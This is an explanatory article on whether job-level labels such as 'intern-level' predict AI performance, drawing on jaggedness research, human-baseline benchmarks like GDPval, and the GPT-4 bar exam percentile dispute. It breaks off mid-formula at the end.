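# Comparing AI systems to human employees: when "intern-level" is a valid basis for delegating work

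## What it means to say an AI works at the level of an intern

A job-level claim is a statement that an AI system performs like a human employee of a named rank, such as an intern, an entry-level researcher or an industry expert. AI companies use such claims to describe their progress, and employers and researchers use them to decide what work to delegate. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". OpenAI says some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days.

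In a livestream in October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the goal of building "an intern-level AI research assistant", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). That phrase compares the system's level with an intern's. At the company's DevDay event on 29 September 2026, Altman used "intern" as the system's job title, saying "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026).

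The only person the definition mentions is a skilled researcher, whose working time is used to measure the size of the tasks. OpenAI did not state how often the system succeeds or how well a real intern would do the same work. Readers supplied their own interpretations. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (2026) describes the system as carrying out "menial tasks", which is an odd description of work that takes a skilled researcher days.

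### Three readings of the label

"Intern-level" can mean that an AI system does the tasks an intern does, could fill an intern's whole job, or needs the same supervision as an intern. A manager will delegate different work depending on which meaning she has in mind.

The task reading is the narrowest. Suppose a research manager wants to repeat last month's experiment on a smaller model and see the new and old results in one chart. The code and data exist, and she can check the chart by rerunning part of the experiment herself. This is a bounded task, meaning a delegated piece of work with stated inputs, a stated end product and a way to check it. If the system has a good record on similar tasks, she can reasonably hand this one over. She doesn't yet have reason to expect it to do what a good intern might do unasked, such as noticing that last month's result looks wrong and telling her. OpenAI's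 phrase "well-defined research tasks" fits this reading best, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) interprets it this way. The article describes people choosing the work and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) doing bounded pieces of it.

Under the job reading, the manager leaves a post empty and sends the system whatever work comes up, including tasks that nobody thought of when they tested it. This requires far more of the system, because a job mixes many tasks. The economist Alex Imas, whom Metz (2026) interviewed for *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, expects machines to take over some of the tasks in most jobs and leave the others to people. Pocket calculators outpaced accountants at arithmetic decades ago but did not replace them. OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide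 whether to deploy a system. None of those duties belongs to an intern, so OpenAI was not claiming to have automated its senior researchers, but its statement leaves open whether it was claiming that the system could fill an intern's post.

On the supervision reading, a manager would plan the same briefings, check-ins and final review for an AI system as for an intern, though perhaps for harder work. OpenAI's phrase "under human direction" suggests this reading, and the company added that its agents still need significant human steering. But the amount of supervision is partly a choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's autonomy by the role its user plays and treats it as a design decision, since developers can use the same model and tools to build an agent that checks in constantly or one that hardly ever does. So running a system with as much supervision as an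 intern gets does not show that this is enough. The kind of supervision also matters. People who train interns know roughly where beginners go wrong, and they count on the intern to ask when stuck.

An AI system can be intern-level under one of these readings but not another. It could finish programming work that most interns could not do and still need checks that no intern needs. Evidence that a system is intern-level under the task reading therefore does not show that it is intern-level under the other two.

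### Who and what is in the comparison

Every job-level claim compares the AI system with a reference group of people, and the result depends on which group is chosen. Much of the literature on such comparisons concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and proposals differ on which humans to use. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult". Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A system that beats the median of that sample on reasoning tests could still rank below every intern in a research laboratory, because laboratories select interns for the skills being tested.

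A human baseline is the measured performance of a reference group on the same test the AI system takes. Burnell and colleagues ask that people and the AI system also get the same instructions, answer in the same format and have the same access to outside tools. OpenAI did not report testing a group of interns on the tasks it gave its agents, so its claim has no intern baseline. It compares the agents to people only loosely, through an estimate of how long the work would take a person.

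An AI system in use is a model together with its instructions, its tools and the software around it, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system. They admit that this has an awkward result: the same model can look more intelligent in a better setup, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. A model that OpenAI calls intern-level when it runs with the company's internal tools may therefore not work at that level in a manager's own office.

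AI systems' abilities are also uneven, or jagged, meaning that their pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks differs markedly from the human pattern. Metz gives two examples. In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, a software engineer in Sri Lanka told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they advised him to walk.

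Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who coined the term "jagged intelligence", contrasted this in 2024 with human abilities, which he said are "all highly correlated and improve linearly all together" from birth to adulthood. If he is right, we can infer a lot about a person from their job title. Someone who can run an experiment can almost certainly also read a calendar and notice an empty file, so nobody needs to test for those abilities.

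Karpathy put the point too strongly. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2011) describes a person's performance across fields of knowledge as only "somewhat correlated", and notes that people are often much better in one field than in another. A brilliant analyst, for example, may be unable to write a memo. But the argument about job titles does not require perfect correlation. It requires human weaknesses to fall in familiar places, whereas the car question shows an AI weakness where few people would think to look. Particular AI weaknesses can also disappear quickly. Metz reports that many of those pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone by April 2026.

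Unevenness also affects a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. Ernest Davis points out in a text for the OECD that designers of human tests assume that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A driving examiner, for example, never checks whether a candidate knows that a car must be taken along to the repair shop to be fixed. This omission is harmless for human candidates, so a pass is good evidence that they are fit to drive, but the test may not cover the ability that fails first in an AI system.

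### Job-based yardsticks since 2005

Researchers used jobs to measure AI long before OpenAI did. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founders, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction they could do acceptably would measure progress. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces the passage with his sample of occupations, which includes receptionist, paralegal, computer programmer, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor.

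Nilsson later loosened the condition so that machines only had to be capable of doing the jobs, rather than actually having taken them over, partly because many of the jobs would disappear anyway. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested running the test by listing economically important jobs and giving the machine a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. Davis's objection applies to this proposal too, because vocational exams are designed for people.

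The employment test applies the job reading in its strongest form, but it has no grades within a job. A machine either does a paralegal's work acceptably or does not, and "acceptably" is undefined. Nilsson also wanted, as Adams and colleagues quote him, "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Later yardsticks mostly leave out teachability, which is much of what an employer looks for in an intern.

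Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" supplied the grades. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system's performance on a task against people:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile
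- Superhuman: better than all humans

"Skilled" here means having the skill the task requires, so when the task is writing English, only literate people fluent in English count. Interns fit the scale badly because someone partway through learning a trade is well above the unskilled but probably below the median practitioner, somewhere in the wide gap between Emerging and Competent.

Morris and colleagues rate breadth separately, as narrow or general, and a general system earns the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so their overall level was Emerging. That single level covered work of quite different quality, and they recommended that developers publish the mix of levels for each system. They left open which tasks should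 count and what share of them a system must master.

Later papers have criticized these gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating breadth as binary and propose five levels of it. For delegation, the most useful part of Morris and colleagues' scheme may be its separate scale for autonomy, which runs from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. They argue that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still have to choose the level, and a lower one may suit the task better. They add that the higher levels may work well only if the system can tell when to ask a human for help.

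In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo adds a time limit to the comparison with humans. He defines a "t-AGI" as a system that outperforms most experts at most kinds of cognitive work when each expert has a fixed time, *t*, to spend on the task. A one-minute AGI would have to outperform experts at answering questions about a short text, a one-hour AGI at problem sets and most tasks in office jobs, a one-day AGI at running scientific experiments or reviewing papers, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects. He chose experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that beating "most humans" at chess or coding means very little. He judged that the systems existing in 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs.

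OpenAI's definition of a research intern, like Ngo's, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its tasks take a few days, which is longer than Ngo's one-day mark, but its other requirements are much weaker. Ngo's system must outperform experts on most cognitive tasks of the specified length, whereas OpenAI's must only carry out research tasks that someone has already defined well. OpenAI's "a few days" therefore doesn't describe a general level of ability.

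### Mollick's objection

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, once advised people using AI to "think of it like an intern", as quoted in Microsoft's *Why one expert says AI is like the world's greatest intern*. He withdrew that advice in November 2024 in *Getting started with AI*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He wrote that recent models were probably "much better than any intern you would hire, but also weirder", and that the comparison led people to use them in very constrained ways.

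Having the wrong picture of an AI can limit how people use it. In a study of medical diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 did no better than doctors without it, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Some of the doctors overruled correct answers. Many also treated the model like a search engine and typed in narrow factual questions, and only a fraction realised that they could paste in the whole case history and ask for a full diagnosis.

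Mollick instead compared AI to an endlessly patient new coworker who forgets everything between conversations and who comes "highly recommended but whose actual abilities are not that clear". He advised people to start with work in their own field, where they can quickly spot wrong answers.

He based his view of interns on experience, without measuring their performance. The first half of that view has still held up. Two years later, OpenAI applied the word "intern" to a system that takes on work that would occupy a skilled researcher for days. A manager who underrates such a system loses some useful help. The second half, the weirdness, does more harm, because it can lead her to check the parts of an AI system's work where an intern would make mistakes and skip the parts where an intern never would.

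In both cases, the developer is using the word "intern" to predict how the system will do on a task she hasn't yet given it. If she calls it intern-level because it did well on Monday's task, how much can she infer from that label about how it will do on a different task on Tuesday?

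## Why a level on one task does not predict the next

Among people, a good result on one task is some evidence of ability at others. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. (A correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly.) A single factor, called *g* (for general intelligence), accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's test scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes *g* as a strong predictor of job performance. Psychologists disagree about whether *g* is a real mental capacity or just a summary of the scores, but a manager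 can use the correlation either way.

Even when two skills are correlated, a person's level on one is only a rough guide to her level on the other. Suppose a candidate is two standard deviations above average at one skill, which puts her in the top 2 or 3% of people. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) If that skill correlates at 0.5 with a second one, the best guess is that she is one standard deviation above average at the second, which is the top 16%. She still has about a one-in-eight chance of being below average at it. An intern's job title supports a firmer prediction, because employers usually look at grades, earlier work and an interview before hiring.

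Psychologists measured these correlations in people, so a manager can apply the figure of 0.5 to a human candidate but can't assume it holds for an AI system.

### Measurement invariance

An AI system's score is comparable with a person's only if the test measures the same ability in both. Measurement invariance is the property that equal scores mean equal ability in two different groups of test takers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, explain it with a simple model of the score on one question:

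score = α + λ × ability + noise

Here λ is how strongly ability affects the score, and α is how easy the question is for a test taker at the zero point of the ability scale. Invariance holds if people and AI systems of equal ability have the same distribution of scores on the test, so α, λ and the noise all have to match. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only that λ match. The questions that more able people do better on are then also the ones that more able systems do better on. But some questions could still be far easier or harder for an AI system than for a person of equal ability, so a manager couldn't use a scale built for people to determine the system's level.

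Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers must test for invariance before they compare people with AI systems. They doubt it holds even between two AI systems. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer could raise a model's average score considerably by training it further on legal questions, but it would be absurd to say that the model's general intelligence had gone up.

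*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared 931 secondary-school students with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test, which each chatbot took 20 times. The overall results were similar, with students averaging 71% and chatbots 76%, but the two groups were often far apart on single questions. Students got question 16 right 43% of the time and chatbots 92%, while on question 22 students scored 66% and chatbots 24%.

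The researchers then compared students and chatbots with equal scores on the rest of the test. One of their two statistical methods still found a clear difference on ten of the 22 questions, with the chatbots doing better on four and worse on six. A teacher who knew only the total mark would have made different mistakes about a chatbot than about a student. All the chatbot answers came from six models, three of them older versions, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

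How hard a task is for people is a rough guide to how hard it is for AI in some fields and close to useless in others, so a manager can't assume that a system that manages the hard tasks can be trusted with the easy ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compares how hard questions are for language models with several human measures of difficulty, and finds little or no positive correlation on most datasets. But *RIDE* (2025) reports that models' accuracy on mathematics problems falls as human-rated difficulty rises, with a correlation of −0.52, and *HUME* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of task and language.

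### The jaggedness index

Meredith Ringel Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure how uneven a system is. They start by converting its score on each task into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the human average:

z = (system's score − human average) / human standard deviation

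They then clip each z-score to lie between −C and C, where C might be 3, so that one vastly superhuman result doesn't swamp the rest. The clipped z-scores together make up the system's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is their standard deviation:

J = √[((z₁ − m)² + (z₂ − m)² + … + (z_N − m)²) / N]

where m is the mean of the z-scores and N is the number of tasks. J is 0 for a system that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task. It can never exceed C.

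Their worked example uses two tasks, AIME 2025 and ARC-AGI-1. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition marked out of 15. People averaged 6.24 on it, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles on which people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores.

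| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Google has since replaced both models, and Morris and colleagues give the figures only to illustrate the method. The human sample for mathematics also consists of competition entrants, whom the paper treats as experts, while the sample for the visual puzzles is broader. Most adults would score close to zero on AIME, so Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics if it were measured against them, and J would rise from 1.50 to about 2.

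The tests' maximum scores also affect the index. A system with full marks on both would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, so J would be 0.47 even though it had no weakness on either. Gemini 3 Pro had little room left to improve in mathematics, which explains part of the fall in J between the two models.

Even so, the example shows how badly we can go wrong if we predict one skill from another as we would for a person. If the two skills correlated at 0.5 among people, we would expect someone who scored +1.99 in mathematics to score about +1.0 in visual reasoning. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one such person in a hundred would score −1.02 or lower. Under the same assumptions, a typical person's J on these two skills would be about 0.4.

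The rule is much more accurate for Gemini 3 Pro. From the model's mathematics score of +2.29, it predicts +1.14 in visual reasoning. The model scored +0.47, and about one in five people with the same mathematics score would do no better. A glaring weakness on a well-known test can shrink to an ordinary one within a single model generation, but a manager's next task may not resemble any well-known test.

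### The common factor among AI models

AI models' abilities also correlate with one another, and more strongly than people's. For the journal version of their study, Ilić and Gignac collected the results of 591 language models on 12 tests in March 2024. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a single factor accounted for 66% of the variation between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

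Epoch AI based the Epoch Capabilities Index on this pattern. The index gives each model a single number for its general capability, which Epoch AI converts into the score it expects the model to get on each benchmark. People make the same inference when they use a job label to predict how well a model will do a particular task, and the high correlations suggest that this often works.

Part of the correlation comes from the choice of tests and models. Ilić and Gignac note that their tests had many questions and so gave very consistent scores, and that none covered spatial ability. Newer models also beat older ones at nearly everything, so a sample that runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 will show high correlations for that reason alone, as Epoch AI warns. Similarly, a sample of people from toddlers to adults would show a close link between vocabulary and running speed.

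When Krakauer removed the time trend from the results of 19 models on five benchmarks, the share of variation explained by the common factor fell only from 90% to 77%. He also found that the factor was weaker after developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The later figure comes from only four models, so it is at most weak evidence that abilities are becoming less correlated.

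The common factor is good evidence that a model which beats its rivals on one task will also beat them on the next, but much weaker evidence that a model at an intern's level on one task will be at that level on the next. Correlations across models compare the models only with each other, so the human average doesn't affect them. For example, the newer of the two Gemini models beat the older one on both tests, as a common factor would predict, yet both were much further above people in mathematics than in visual reasoning. In the formula for measurement invariance, the correlations are evidence about λ, but a comparison with people also depends on α.

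A manager can partly solve this problem if researchers have already measured people on a benchmark that resembles the task she wants to delegate. She can estimate the model's score on that benchmark from its general capability and compare the estimate with the human baseline. The general capability score is less useful by itself. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ because modelling assumptions set the size of the intervals on both scales, so equal steps on the index need not be equal steps in ability. The distance between a point marked "intern" and a point marked "expert" would also depend on those assumptions.

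How well benchmark scores predict performance on work unlike any benchmark depends on why the common factor exists. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world a model could fall far below its usual level on a task its developer had not trained it for.

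The article provides slight evidence for the contingent explanation. The common factor accounts for about half of the variation in its data, and a second, much weaker pattern pairs strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models show it most clearly. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the gains apparently did not carry over to advanced mathematics. The pattern was only borderline statistically significant. A benchmark of something unusual would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data, so they can't tell what counts as unusual.

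### Jobs with one weak step

Many delegated tasks consist of several steps that all have to succeed, so a system with a high average success rate per step can still fail at most of the tasks. Suppose that repeating an experiment takes six steps. An AI system succeeds 98% of the time at five of them and 30% of the time at the sixth, noticing when a data file is corrupt. Its average is 87%, but its chance of finishing the job is 0.98⁵ × 0.30, or 27%. An intern who succeeds 85% of the time at every step has a slightly lower average but finishes 0.85⁶, or 38%, of such jobs. Some scoring rules, such as the soft minimum, give extra weight to a system's weakest abilities for this reason.

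The multiplication assumes that nobody repairs a failed step and that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. In practice, failures often occur together, for example when someone misreads the instructions at the start. If failures overlap as much as they can, the job succeeds as often as its least reliable step does, so the system would finish 30% of jobs and the intern 85%.

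Dominic Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, uses the same multiplication to show how an employer can benefit from uneven ability. If she can split the job cheaply, she can give each step to whichever worker is better at it. If the intern checks the data file and the AI system does the other five steps, the chance of finishing rises to 0.98⁵ × 0.85, or 77%, about twice the intern's chance alone.

The gain depends on knowing the system's weak step. An employer who mistakenly gives the intern one of the system's five strong steps, and leaves the data check to the system, finishes only 24% of jobs, fewer than either worker would alone. The employer must also be able to divide the job. Coey notes that in messy jobs she may have to hand over whole bundles of tasks, and she gains little if each bundle mixes things AI does well with things it does badly.

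### Gans's model of hidden weak spots

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans studies what happens when users don't know where an AI system's weak spots are. He places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system has the right answer at randomly scattered points and estimates the answers in between from the nearest known point on either side. Its expected error is zero at a known point and greatest halfway between two known points, and it is greater in long gaps than in short ones.

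Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, where the longer spans sag more. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A user who needs spans under 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the first average and refuse it based on the second. The difference is larger when the known points fall at random, because the average task then falls in a gap twice the average length.

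He derives a rule from this for when to use the system. The value of using it on a task is 1 − σ²/q, where σ² is the expected squared error and q is the user's tolerance for error. Tolerance is higher when the stakes are low or the answer is easy to check. Not using the system has a value of 0. Within a gap of length X, the average of σ² is X/6, so over all tasks it is (2/λ)/6, or 1/(3λ). A user who cannot tell good tasks from bad ones should therefore adopt the system only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

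A user who can see σ² in advance will use the system only where σ² is below q, and she always gains something from having it. When q is exactly 1/(3λ), a user who cannot see σ² gains nothing on average. By Gans's formula, a user who can see it gains about a third of the value of a flawless answer per task. A manager who has only the label "intern-level" is in the same position as the user who cannot see σ², and knowing which tasks to hand over can be worth more to her than a modest improvement in the system.

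Improving the system still helps. If the developer doubles the number of known points, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. The walker still spends 80% of her time on the longer spans, so the system is as uneven as before relative to its average. But every span is now under 6 metres, so she can cross safely without knowing which ones are longer. Weak spots can therefore persist through any number of improvements and still stop mattering for a given piece of work.

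Gans's model is theoretical, and he assumes that users' tasks fall evenly along the line. If developers train mostly on the kinds of work that customers bring, users will land in long gaps less often than the model predicts, except when their work is unusual. He also finds that when tasks differ in many ways, users are slow to learn where a system is reliable.

### When one success is enough

Coey argues that it can be misleading to judge AI by its worst performance. The more uneven a system is, the further its average and best abilities will have passed human level by the time its worst ability gets there. An employer who waits until a system is "intern-level" at every task will therefore miss out on a lot of useful work. He accepts that worst-case performance should be the standard where a single mistake could do irreversible harm. But in some work, such as searching for a proof or for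 a material with certain properties, one success is enough if candidates are easy to check.

Repeated attempts can make a weak ability useful in such work. A system that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If it keeps making the same mistake, though, the attempts aren't independent and the chance is lower, which is one reason to run repeated-trial tests.

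Coey's argument gives the manager a good reason to delegate some tasks at which the system usually fails, because she can check the results easily. That reason would hold even if nobody had compared the system with an intern, so it doesn't make the label a better predictor. If she wants a setting that makes her experiment run twice as fast, she can let the system try ten and time each one. A summary of the research literature is harder to delegate this way. Ten drafts give her ten chances of a good one, but she would have to search the literature herself to find out which of them had missed an important paper.

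## Benchmarks scored against people

A manager who wants better evidence than a job label can look for a benchmark that resembles her task and on which researchers have tested both people and AI systems. Researchers build such a benchmark by choosing tasks, recruiting people to do them, giving the people and the AI systems matching conditions, and scoring all the work by the same rules. If a system scores as high as experts do, its developer can call it "expert-level" on that benchmark. A mistake at any step can make that claim false, or true only of a group of people or a kind of work that the manager doesn't care about.

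Many benchmarks have no human scores. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. When researchers do test people, the results are often hard to rely on. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI.

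### Setting a human baseline

Researchers often choose benchmark tasks that are easy to obtain. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% reused material from human exams or earlier benchmarks. A model's score on an exam written for people can mislead. The AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A student who can solve an AIME problem could almost certainly solve it with larger numbers and a calculator, but Bean and colleagues warn that a language model's score on the original problems wouldn't predict its score on versions with larger numbers.

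Examiners also rarely ask the same question twice in different words, but rewording a question can change a language model's answer. A model may also have seen the questions, or similar ones, during training. Models did significantly worse on new questions like those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, than on the originals.

A human baseline needs enough people, all from the group named in the claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to state how many people they tested, what qualifications those people had and how they recruited them. Suppose a company tests ten of its interns, who average 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average for interns of that kind could plausibly be from about 49% to 71%, so the company can't tell whether a system that scores 66% is better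 or worse than the average intern. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Testing people and AI systems under the same conditions is difficult. People get tired, and someone paid by the question has a reason to rush. A developer can run a system ten times and submit the best result, but few employers would let a job candidate do the same. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to describe the human participants' resources and report any differences from the AI test, though it doesn't require the conditions to be identical.

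Scoring can also favour one side. In 81.3% of the benchmarks, researchers marked at least some answers by exact matching, so an answer counted only if it was the same as the stored one. About a fifth used structured formats that can be difficult for models in themselves. A system that knows the answer but gets the layout wrong then scores zero, although a manager reading an intern's work would hardly notice the layout. (These percentages are approximate. On the 46 papers that two reviewers read, they agreed only moderately.)

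### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

The best-known dispute about a human baseline concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, with a score in about the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, with 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice questions and 140 out of 200 on the essays.

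The organisation that writes the bar exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for the percentile it reported for GPT-4. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI's figure fitted a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeaters score much lower than first-time candidates. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam.

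He then estimated GPT-4's percentile against three other groups:

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The abstract of his paper gives 48th instead of 45th for the whole exam in the last row.)

GPT-4's score is 298 in every row. Its rank falls so far because excluding people who failed the exam removes many of the people it beat. GPT-4 beats 62 out of 100 first-time candidates. Martínez's figures imply that about 31 of the 100 fail, and GPT-4 beats all of those. Without them, it beats 31 of the remaining 69, or about 45%.

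Martínez's percentiles are estimates. For the two lower rows, he assumed that scores follow a bell curve. The researchers who first worked out GPT-4's percentile rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how those researchers had graded the essays, so the essay percentiles are the least certain. People also take the exam without books, whereas Martínez considers GPT-4's attempt effectively open-book because it had learned from so much text.

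The right row depends on the decision. A law firm considering giving GPT-4 a junior lawyer's work should use the last one, because the people who would otherwise do that work have passed the exam. The firm should also look at the separate multiple-choice and essay scores, because answering multiple-choice questions is not part of the work clients pay for. Compared with qualified lawyers, GPT-4 scored well above the middle on multiple-choice questions and near the bottom on essays.

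### GDPval

OpenAI later built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark much closer to paid work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. They were chosen for their high total wages, from occupations in which at least 60% of tasks are digital. Professionals from these occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The professionals estimated that a task takes a professional about seven hours on average, and other experts checked their estimates.

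The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. A second professional in the same field reads the request and ranks two unlabeled deliverables, one from the model and one from a human expert. The model wins if the grader prefers its work, ties if the grader rates the two equally good, and otherwise loses. The researchers ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result. Graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

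At the launch in autumn 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. On this measure, 50% means that a model equals the professionals only if there are no ties. If a model and a professional are equally good and 10% of comparisons end in ties, each wins 45%, so the model's wins and ties come to 55%. Epoch AI reports both the win rate and the rate of wins plus ties, so a manager comparing two models needs the same measure for both. Two expert graders judging the same pair of deliverables agreed only 71% of the time.

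The overall rate averaged over large differences between kinds of work. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that graders usually preferred the two leading models to people at software development, but that no model beat people at every job task. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for its formatting and GPT-5 for its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. Win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, a pattern that researchers study directly when they measure time horizons. Five tasks are very few to represent an occupation, so the score for a manager's own occupation deserves little weight.

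Scores rose quickly. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reported a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% for that model, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's later announcements have no comparable figure. *GPT-5.6* (2026), published that July, instead reported Elo points on a variant called GDPval-AA v2, and the tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, include no GDPval score.

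Elo ratings come from chess and are based on who beats whom. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, has 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 254 points means that graders would prefer the newer model's work about 81% of the time. That helps someone choose between the two models, but it doesn't show how either compares with a professional unless professionals' work is rated on the same scale. Patwardhan and colleagues had anticipated this kind of change, writing that they could replace the human baseline with increasingly strong models so that the benchmark could keep measuring improvement. After that replacement, the result no longer shows whether a model's work is "expert-level".

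### What a GDPval score is worth to a manager

A win rate becomes more useful when we add the time it takes to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who lets a model try a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

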